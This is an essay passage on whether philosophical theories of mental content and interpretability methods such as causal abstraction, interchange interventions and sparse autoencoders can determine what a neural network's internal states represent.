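|---|---|---|
| Probability that the disk fails | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of no backup if the disk fails | −100 | −20 |
| Value of no backup if it survives | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a backup if the disk fails | −5 | −1 |
| Value of a backup if it survives | −5 | −9 |
| Overall score for no backup | −10 | −10 |
| Overall score for a backup | −5 | −5 |

Reading B raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.5 and divides the values attached to failure by five. It lowers the probability of survival from 0.9 to 0.5 and multiplies the values attached to survival by 1.8. The same conversion works for any other option the agent might have, so both readings always predict the same choice. They still agree if the agent learns something new and updates its probabilities in the standard way. But on reading A, the agent thinks failure is unlikely and would hate it, while on reading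 B, it thinks failure is as likely as not and would mind it much less.

Looking inside the agent could help here. Suppose it has an internal state that rises and falls with signs of disk trouble, and disks fail one time in ten when the state is at its present level. An information theory would then favour reading A. Chalmers notes that theorists increasingly combine information with use, and combining them can decide between readings in cases like this. But this works only if we assume the agent's estimates are roughly accurate, since a very pessimistic agent could have the same internal state and treat it as a sign of even odds.

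### Dogs, foxes and flies

Combining theories helps less because they share a weakness to some extent. The frog whose neural state could mean either *fly* or *fly or bee* is an example of what philosophers call the disjunction problem, named for readings that join two contents with "or". The problem first arose for theories based on causes and information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a state that dogs normally cause but a fox in poor light sometimes causes too, so its content could be either *dog* or *dog or fox*.

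We could count only what causes the state in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the fox, but not the image of the dog on the retina, through which the dog affects the brain. The state correlates with that image at least as well as with dogs. Language models have a similar problem. A text-only model learns about dogs only through text, so a state that tracks dogs in a story also tracks certain patterns of words. Chalmers asks whether such a model's attitudes are mainly about words or about the world as well, and calls the question tricky.

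The usual solution in the frog's case was to appeal to the state's function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training, like natural selection, can give a state a function. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction that reduces prediction error. Function helps to explain why the fox is a mistake, but it is less useful for choosing between contents that coincided in the past. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things because toads that did so caught more flies. The philosopher Karen Neander takes the toad's state to represent small, dark, moving things, but *fly* and *food* fit much the same history. Similarly, training might preserve a state because it helps a model to match verbs to subjects. Its content could be "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb is coming". If these went together throughout the training text, representing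 either one would have reduced error by the same amount. Unlike the biologist, though, the researcher may still have the history she needs, because the training text may still exist and she can search it for sentences in which only one of the two was true.

The way a system uses an internal state can also fit more than one meaning. Kevin Meng and colleagues located activations in the language model GPT-J that mattered for its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited the model to say Rome. The edited model also gave related answers, such as advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggested that it had a new belief. But Chalmers reports that when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit may have given the model something closer to a habit of favouring Rome after the words "Eiffel Tower". More tests could count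 against one of these readings, but any finite set of effects will fit some content that is narrower or broader than the one the researcher had in mind.

Jerry Fodor, who gave the disjunction problem its best-known form, proposed that some causal links depend on others. A painted mule can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras cause that thought. If zebras stopped causing it, painted mules would too, but zebras could still cause it if painted mules did not. On his account, this asymmetry is why the thought is about zebras. A researcher could try to test for the same asymmetry in a network by training away one response and checking whether the other survived, although the result might depend on the training method.

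Another group of theories holds that structure matters, so a set of states represents colours if the relations among the states mirror the relations among colours. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this is not enough alone, because different sets of properties can stand in the same relations. They describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 small grids and a few examples of how to use words like "left" and "right". GPT-3 extended the pattern correctly to new grids, and could do so even when the experimenters had rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched ordinary usage. This is good evidence that GPT-3 had the structure of a space of directions, but it also shows that the structure could fit more than one assignment of directions to words.

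According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution to the disjunction problem is generally accepted. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, said that none of the existing information-based or functional theories picks out content as fine-grained as we usually take mental content to be.

### Three conditions on one feature

Researchers can test a label without waiting for philosophers to agree. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Jacqueline Harding starts with the conditions of information and use, adds that the state must be able to misrepresent the property, and turns all three conditions into experiments.

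Harding illustrates the conditions with an invented case. BERT, an early language model, is judging whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, she first needs evidence that the activations carry information about parts of speech. Harding measures it as

information = uncertainty before seeing the activation − uncertainty after seeing it.

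If half of the researcher's test words are nouns and half are verbs, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 1 bit before probing. A probe that is always 90% confident, and right 90% of the time, reduces that to about 0.47 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 0.53 bits of information about part of speech, and a better probe might extract more.

She then tests whether BERT uses this information. She alters the activations so that probes become less certain whether a word is a noun or a verb, while the results of probes for other properties stay the same. If BERT was using the information, it should perform worse on sentences where the part of speech matters. If it also performs worse where the part of speech could not matter, she has probably disturbed something else.

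Finally, she goes back to the sentence about waltzes. If the probes classify the word as a verb, she changes the activation until they classify it as a noun. BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If it does, she has evidence that BERT misrepresented the word and that this contributed to the mistake.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses conditions very similar to the first two but omits the third, misrepresentation, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something does not explain success or failure on its own. That is a fair point about explanation, but we still need the third condition to rule out readings on which the state is never wrong.

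Even a feature that passes all three tests may have several candidate contents. "Waltzes" is a noun, but it is also the object of a verb. If every noun in the test sentences were an object, an experiment could not tell which property BERT was representing. Researchers can easily fix this by adding sentences in which nouns are subjects. In general, though, they would have to hold constant every other property the activations might carry, and they can only do this for properties they have thought of. Harding expects some of the properties that activations carry to be quite alien to us. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, she allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent.

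Harding also explains why such experiments are still needed even with complete access. We can fully describe the arithmetic that the later layers perform on an activation and still learn very little about how they handle properties like being a noun. Researchers use probes as a substitute for an interpretation that nobody can read directly from the arithmetic.

### An adder with one odd answer

The waltzes experiment relied on English grammar to establish that "noun" was the right answer. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), described a case where the standard itself is in doubt. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*. Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All the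 person's past answers fit both functions. Saying that the person was disposed to answer 125 doesn't answer the sceptic, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it correct.

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a researcher tries all 10,000 possible inputs. The network gives the correct sum every time except for 68 + 57, when it gives 5. Unlike Kripke's sceptic, she does not have to guess about untried cases. The weights fix every output, and she can trace how each one came about. On one description, the network adds and has made a mistake. On another, it computes a function that equals the sum everywhere except at 68 + 57, where its value is 5, and the network has made no mistakes.

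If she looks inside the network, she might find a general mechanism for adding, like the one that places numbers on a circle in networks that learn clock arithmetic, together with a unit that overrides it for this one input. That would rule out the idea that the network had simply memorised 10,000 answers, but it would not show that the override was an error. Similarly, a payroll program may contain a line that treats one employee differently, and a reader cannot tell from the code whether this is a bug or a special arrangement.

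Geiger and colleagues discuss a parallel case. A network is given two pairs of symbols and must classify them as alike or not. The pairs are alike if both contain matching symbols or both contain different ones. A simple algorithm for this compares the symbols in each pair and then compares the two results. The network closely follows this algorithm, in that the two respond in matching ways to matching interventions. But one pair of different symbols puts the network into the state it normally enters for identical symbols, and it then gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the pair. However, a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, and under that description the network misrepresented nothing. Strictly speaking, on Geiger and colleagues' theory, the network implements the more complicated algorithm.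 They conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation in such cases only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description.

They suggest some reasons for doing so. A larger system containing the network might treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. The simpler algorithm might also be a better guide to new cases. If a child uses the simple method to solve the task with shapes and faces, we can expect the child to solve it with arrows too.

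The researcher has already tried every input, but could train the adder further. If a little training on other sums made the 5 disappear, this would suggest that the exception was incidental to how the network adds. Someone who preferred the other description could reply that the network used to compute one function correctly and has now learned another.

Facts about the network's origin look more promising, and facts about other networks might matter too, but neither kind is in the network's weights. If the training data gave 125 as the answer to 68 + 57, a theory based on training function would count 5 as a mistake. If a typing error in the data gave 5, the same theory might count 5 as correct, though the designers would still want to fix it. In his postscripts to "Radical Interpretation" (1983), Lewis said that he had posed the problem of Karl "in an unduly individualistic way", since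 Karl is a member of a kind. Similarly, if a hundred other networks trained in the same way answered 125, that would be a reason to treat the one that answered 5 as faulty.

### The same weights on Twin Earth

Putnam argued in 1975 that meaning depends partly on the environment, even when nothing has gone wrong. This view is called externalism. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that its rivers and seas contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. When we say "water", we refer to H₂O, while our counterparts on Twin Earth refer to XYZ, even if nothing in their heads reveals the difference.

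Laboratories on the two planets might likewise train networks on identical text, written before anyone knew any chemistry, and end up with identical weights. If Putnam is right, a state that represents water in one network represents XYZ in the other, and inspecting the networks could not reveal which is which. This is a problem for any approach that starts from the internal facts alone. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Robert Stalnaker describes Lewis's approach as the most explicit and developed internalist strategy he knows of.

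Chalmers has three replies. We can give the interpreter facts about the environment as well, although it may be hard to say in advance which ones are needed, and some may be unknown. We can settle for narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends only on what is inside the system. Or we can mix the two, using environmental facts where we have them and a description like "the clear liquid around here" where we don't.

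For many practical purposes the third reply seems sufficient. If a model is planning to flood a building, it matters little which liquid its internal states refer to. The replies are less convincing when we know little about a system's surroundings. The Othello network was given only lists of codes, and a process unrelated to any board game could have produced the same lists. If we ignore where the codes came from, we can say that the network represents 64 things, each in one of three states, and how those states change. Many things besides an Othello board could fit that description.

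Facts about the environment can also rule out some interpretations. One objection to Putnam's reading of "cat" as referring to cherries was that cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Goldstein and Levinstein trace a similar causal chain, from cats through text to a model's activations, to defend the idea that a model can represent cats it has never seen. If this causal history helps determine what a representation means, the cherry reading is wrong, and a researcher who looked only at the weights would miss the evidence against it.

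### Is there one log to recover?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that a thought logger may have no unique sequence of thoughts to record. Interpretivism holds that a system's attitudes are whichever ones make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, but several incompatible sets of attitudes might do this equally well. The log would then depend partly on its designers' choices and could not simply record facts about the system. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find stricter constraints.

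The two readings of the disk agent show that the worry is real if choices are the only evidence. But the objection needs two logs that fit the internal organisation equally well, as well as the choices, and the abstract does not give an example. The objection also moves quickly from the claim that the evidence underdetermines a system's attitudes to the claim that there may be no unique attitudes to find. Chomsky challenged the same step in Quine.

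Testing will distinguish between many rival logs. A chess program might have the goal of winning, or the goal of playing whatever move a grandmaster would play. Both goals usually lead to the same move. To test which one the program has, a researcher could give it an opponent with a known weakness, chosen so that the quickest way to win is a move no grandmaster would normally play. Other differences between logs are harmless. Lewis pointed out that the zero and the unit for measuring desire are arbitrary, so two logs that differ only in their scales are as compatible as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature.

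Chalmers can also avoid part of the objection, since he does not rely on interpretivism alone and is willing to revise categories like belief and desire to suit AI systems. But the adder is a problem for his project too. Before a logger could record "believes that 68 + 57 = 5", someone would have to decide whether the network was adding at all, and they could not determine that from the weights. The logger's designers could at least state which facts about training and environment they used to settle such cases, so that a reader who preferred a different standard could see which entries would change.

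## Do tests on a network's mechanism single out one explanation?

In the example of the adder that answered 5 to 68 + 57, it was unclear which function the network computes. Even when everyone agrees on the function, a network could compute it by different steps, and those steps affect what its internal states represent. Suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. If it first checks whether at least one is on, one of its internal states plausibly means "at least one switch is on". If it works differently, it may have no such state. Researchers test hypotheses about these steps by intervening on the network. If such tests always ruled out all but one algorithm, they would also settle much of what the internal states represent.

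### Two algorithms for one function

The function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two algorithms that compute it:

- The OR–NAND algorithm computes (A OR B) AND (A NAND B). It checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1.
- The two-case algorithm computes (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). It checks for each of the two ways in which exactly one input can be 1.

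| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | A AND NOT B | NOT A AND B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms always give the right answer, so watching inputs and outputs will not reveal which one a network uses, but an interchange intervention might. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces one internal value with the value it had when the network ran on another input, the source. She lets the rest of the computation run as usual, then makes the corresponding replacement in a candidate algorithm and checks whether it gives the same output as the network.

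Suppose the base input is A = 0, B = 0 and the source input is A = 1, B = 1. In the OR–NAND algorithm, replacing the base value of A OR B with the source value changes it from 0 to 1. A NAND B keeps its base value of 1, so the output becomes 1, although both inputs normally give 0. In the two-case algorithm, A AND NOT B is 0 for both inputs, so replacing it leaves the output at 0. A single neuron therefore can't pass the test both as A OR B and as A AND NOT B.

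To run the test, the researcher needs an alignment map, which pairs states of the network with values of the algorithm's variables. For example, it might pair A OR B with the third neuron in a layer and count any activation above 0.5 as 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If their outputs match every time, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map.

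One network can appear to implement either algorithm, depending on which parts of it the researcher examines. Suppose the first layer has three neurons, which compute A OR B, A NAND B, and a copy of A. The second layer has two neurons. One fires if all three first-layer neurons are on, and the other fires if the OR and NAND neurons are on and the copy of A is off. The network outputs 1 if either second-layer neuron fires.

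If we align the OR–NAND algorithm with the first layer, the accuracy is 100%. Whenever the OR and NAND neurons are both on, exactly one second-layer neuron fires, whatever the copy of A is doing. If we align the two-case algorithm with the second layer, the accuracy is again 100%. The two explanations do not really conflict here, because the network computes the OR–NAND algorithm's variables and then uses them to compute those of the two-case algorithm. It is less clear that we could reconcile every pair of successful explanations this way.

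### Thousands of readings of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one answer can satisfy an interpretability method's criteria, a property statisticians call identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could keep searching after finding an explanation that worked.

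They began with the two algorithms above and looked for groups of neurons that would pass the interchange test. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections, and they called it perfect if it still computed XOR correctly after they removed everything else. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but if we count only activations above 1.5, it is an AND gate. The readings of connected neurons had to be consistent, but the perfect circuits still had an average of 535.8 complete readings each.

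These totals probably overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, but both could be true, since a network could carry out an algorithm twice. The interpretations of a single circuit are harder to reconcile because they assign different gates to the same neuron. But those interpretations only had to fit the neurons' activations, and interchange interventions might have ruled out many of them.

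Still, unique explanations were rare. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many networks and other logic gates, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and that of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000.

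Networks that had to compute several gates at once, by contrast, had fewer explanations for each gate, although the decline was not statistically significant beyond four gates. This is probably because they had fewer spare neurons. Language models perform an enormous number of tasks, which might make them less ambiguous than these results suggest, but they are also vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

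### A map for every algorithm

In the XOR experiments, an alignment map had to pair each variable with whole neurons. Researchers usually allow more freedom, because a network may spread a variable across many neurons. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a map that rotates the activations, so researchers can replace the value along a direction instead of the value of a neuron. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation.

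Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what follows if the map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
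- At every layer, for each possible output, there is some activation that would make the network give that output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The theorem covers replacements with values that the network can produce from real inputs, the kind of replacement researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice. For example, they prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random.

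The proof can show, for example, that any network that computes XOR implements the OR–NAND algorithm. It recodes the activations in one layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. We can then read any variable off any coordinate. To find A OR B, we look up which input the number stands for and work out the answer.

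An interchange intervention now produces a mixture of coordinates from different inputs. For example, the coordinate we have assigned to A OR B may come from the input (1, 1), while the other coordinates come from (0, 0). Such a mixture never arises when the network runs normally, so we are free to choose which activation it decodes to. The OR–NAND algorithm would output 1 for this mixture, so we choose an activation from which the network outputs 1. The third assumption guarantees that one exists, and there are infinitely many, so every mixture can have its own. We then extend the map to the rest of the space, keeping it reversible. For algorithms with more steps, we repeat the construction layer by layer.

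This proof depends very little on the network. Whoever constructs the map has to work out what the algorithm would do after each replacement and build that answer into the map. Someone who preferred the two-case algorithm could construct a map the same way, using that algorithm's answers.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps. In one experiment, they used Pythia, a family of fairly small language models, and sentences like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. With an elaborate non-linear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with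 random weights, which had not learned anything. These models can't do the task, so the theorem does not apply to them, and the trained map must have been supplying the solution.

Other maps were harder to learn. In a different experiment that also involved judging whether two pairs of objects were alike, one of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested copied the first object and left everything else to the final step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the maps they trained were too limited. So a failed search for an algorithm does not show that no map would have found it. The map for the sentences about giving also had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in its training.

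### Rocks, walls and networks

This result has another precedent besides Quine's rival manuals. Putnam argued in 1988, and Searle in 1992, that on a naive theory of computation almost any physical object implements almost any program. Suppose a program goes through the states X, Y, X, while a rock in the sun goes through three slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If we define X as "r₁ or r₃" and Y as "r₂", the rock has also gone through X, Y, X. If running a program only requires a sequence of states that we can match with the program's, the rock has run it.

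Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementing a program requires much more than this. A program determines what would have happened if it had started in a different state, which the definitions of X and Y don't specify. He also required the program's states to have several components, each realised by a separate part of the physical system, with the same causal relations among the parts as among the components. A rock is very unlikely to meet these conditions.

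The theorem shows that conditions of this kind may not be enough. Interchange interventions test what would have happened otherwise, and they change one variable while leaving others alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. Its conclusion is more modest in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already give the right outputs, whereas Putnam's argument applies even to a rock. Chalmers could object that the coordinates of an arbitrary codebook are not genuine parts of a network, but he would then have to say what the genuine parts are. Counting only single neurons seems too strict, since trained networks often spread information across many of them.

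Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every algorithm for which there is a suitable map, however contrived the map is. They reason that anyone with the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm describes, and on the view of causation they adopt, a causal explanation provides this kind of control. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

Geiger and colleagues think it would be hard to ask for more than a codebook if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network at one time. We are almost never in that position. We usually see a small sample of what a network does and want to know how it will handle other inputs, or how it will behave after further training. The task may also be open-ended, such as summarising a text. A codebook does not help with any of this because it has no entries for cases that its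 author did not consider. Useful predictions require an algorithm whose variables correspond to states native to how the network works. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues on tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers. Finding the internal variables for such a task helped to predict how well a model would do on variants of it, such as prices in Turkish lira.

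This seems right about what makes the codebook a bad explanation. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the codebook's complexity makes it hard to find, and they note that Sutter and colleagues often failed to learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That fits the results for the algorithm that copied the first object, but training found perfect maps for language models with random weights, so we can't rely on bad maps being hard to learn.

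They also conclude that a state's causal role, as captured by causal abstraction, is not enough to justify claims about what the state represents, and that such claims are closely connected to what we want to explain. If so, the mechanism alone does not determine content, and two researchers who want to predict different things could have good reasons to prefer different maps.

### Which maps should count?

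An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which are too simple to contain a codebook. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose along with the model's performance during training, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage. This suggests the linear maps' accuracy depended on something about the model.

But nobody has shown that networks represent everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against it, including small networks that store sequences in a way no linear map can recover. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, which is some support for restricting the maps to linear ones, although most researchers have looked only with linear methods. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma here, because we may miss variables that the network uses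 if we insist on linear maps, but we have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much if we allow non-linear ones. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled it.

Linear maps can be misleading too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the model predicts "is" or "are".

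Suppose the model predicts "are" when its activation along this second direction is positive. With the gender neuron's activation listed first, "The man next to the counter" might give (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" might give (1, −0.5), so the model correctly predicts "is" for both. If we treat the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) as a feature and copy its strength from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man, the strength rises by 1.42. This moves the activation to about (0, 0.5), and the model predicts "are". The model never uses the gender neuron, yet the result makes it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural.

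*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can produce this illusion under three conditions: one direction separates the inputs into two classes, another direction steers the output, and the inputs within each class are close enough together. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. The problem also arises in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. An interpretability benchmark had proposed that a plausible part of the model's method for adding two-digit numbers is a variable that records whether to carry a one. The experimenters looked for this variable by training a map that rotated the activations and then applied a linear adjustment to two dimensions. The map was good at producing the expected changes in the model's answers. For example, in a successful intervention, copying the variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 would change the answer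 from 91 to 81.

But when the experimenters deleted those two dimensions, the model's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two dimensions at random had no noticeable effect on average. The small drop is strong evidence that the model did not need the supposed carry variable, but it is not conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, models can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

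They also compared these parasite features with a genuine feature for ordinary subject-verb agreement. For the genuine feature, activations from sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produced plural verbs. For the parasites, ordinary activations lay in a neutral region, and only an intervention moved them into a region that changed the output. Researchers could check for this difference before drawing conclusions from a high interchange accuracy.

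Simplicity is a less reliable guide. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the smallest circuit or the fewest variables still left more than one explanation. They also question whether it is reasonable to reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron than its rival. A preference for simple algorithms may be sensible if they tend to predict better, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, but then the main reason to prefer them is their predictive success.

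Testing a map on new inputs has a better record, since it exposed the map that failed on unfamiliar names. The test can rule out more maps when the new inputs differ more from the old ones. The parasite features passed tests on held-out examples because those examples were of the same kind as the training examples. If two maps both kept working on very different inputs, generalisation would give us no reason to choose between them.

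Some disagreements about maps concern where a variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented. For that, a researcher also has to specify which group of the network's variables corresponds to each variable of the algorithm.

### From an effect to a role

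Researchers often call an internal state "the mechanism" for a behaviour after showing that changing the state changes the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this goes beyond the evidence. Suppose replacing a group of activations makes a model refuse a request. This shows that the replacement is sufficient to cause refusals on the prompts tested. But the model may also be able to refuse without those activations, and replacing a different group might have worked equally well.

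Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method had established, often because of verbs like "encodes". They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

They recommend stating which hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish and checking whether the differences matter for the task. A group of dimensions that contains several related concepts may be enough for steering a model, but editing one fact requires separating it from related facts. On this approach, an explanation does not have to be unique, but its author has to know which alternatives remain and what would go wrong if one of them were true.

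Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A part of a system is causally relevant if changing it affects the system's behaviour, but this doesn't establish its causal role, which is what the part does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but the birds recover if scientists permanently destroy the same region. The immediate effect was partly due to the disruption of downstream regions, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region normally does. Similarly, when researchers delete one component of a language model, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss.

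To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation it is supposed to perform and predicting which intermediate quantities should and should not change after an intervention. They describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Activity in both halves of the brain predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could therefore maintain the plan and help restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have ruled out that it recovered by itself.

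The same advice helps with the invented XOR network. With the input A = 1, B = 0, switching off the neuron that copies A leaves the output at 1 but makes a different second-layer neuron fire. Neither short algorithm predicts this change, because neither includes both layers. A longer algorithm that computes the OR and NAND values, combines them with A, and then checks the two cases does predict it. In this network, the two rival explanations both passed the test only because it recorded just the final output.

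Better experiments will not always reveal one longer explanation that includes all the successful shorter ones. The theorem applies to long algorithms as well as short ones, so a contrived map could also be made to fit a longer list of predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to satisfy several different criteria at once. This would help most if the criteria failed in different ways. A parasite feature can have high interchange accuracy, but an experimenter may detect it by deleting it or by checking where ordinary activations lie. A codebook may fit every replacement in a list and then fail on a new name. No set of criteria has been proven to leave exactly one explanation, but an explanation that passes several such tests is much less likely to be an artefact of the map.

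Researchers may also be able to tell that two networks work in the same way without describing how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not contribute to the behaviour, then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they are not, the two networks probably share an interpretation. Sun and Toneva call the resulting score congruity, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

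They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built the networks to use six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They also applied the method to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier work had found to use different circuits to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

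This evidence is useful because it gives researchers some reason to apply results from a small model to a large one. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva first have to know which parts of a network matter, and the tiny XOR network had 85 circuits that could each compute XOR alone. The method also compares activations by how well a linear function can turn one set into the other, so it relies on an assumption about how networks encode information. And researchers can't tell from a high score what the shared interpretation is. If the OR–NAND and two-case algorithms both fit one network perfectly, they may fit its congruent partner just as well.

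## Are the features extracted from a language model its own concepts?

To run an interchange intervention, a researcher first has to guess which variables a network uses. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appeal to researchers partly because they supply candidates without that guess. An SAE learns a list of directions, called its dictionary. If an entry responds to text about coffee, that alone doesn't show that the model has a concept of coffee, because SAE training rewards short descriptions of the model's activations as well as accurate ones. The entry could be in the dictionary because it is a convenient summary, whether or not the model uses it.

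### Choosing axes for a plane

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has two entries at right angles. Any such pair can rebuild every activation exactly, so the pairs differ only in their sparsity penalty. The penalty for an activation is λ times the sum of its strengths along the two directions, ignoring minus signs. If every activation has length 1, the average penalties are as follows.

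| Activations | Horizontal and vertical axes | Axes rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly around a circle | 1.27λ | 1.27λ |
| Half at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1) | 1λ | 1.41λ |

When the activations are spread evenly, rotating the axes shortens the descriptions of some activations and lengthens others, but the total stays the same at every angle. The pair of axes that training ends with therefore depends on the random values it started from. When the activations lie along two lines, the axes that follow those lines give the shortest total description, so training favors that pair from any starting point.

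Even if activations are spread evenly over a plane, the way the network uses them might give the plane natural axes. A later layer might respond only to the horizontal part of an activation, so that changes in the vertical part had no effect on the model's output. An SAE would not detect this, because its loss depends on the activations and not on how the network uses them.

### Training twice

A simple way to check whether an SAE's features depend on arbitrary choices is to train it again from different random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same text in the same order. They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the overall cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They called an entry shared if its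 similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) for both the direction the SAE uses to detect the feature and the one it uses to rebuild the activation. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost never that close.

Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 30% of their features when each SAE had 131,000 features and was trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B. SAEs with 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even when the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

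Agreement depends on the method. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the strengths, like the one in the table, agreed more than the popular TopK kind, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

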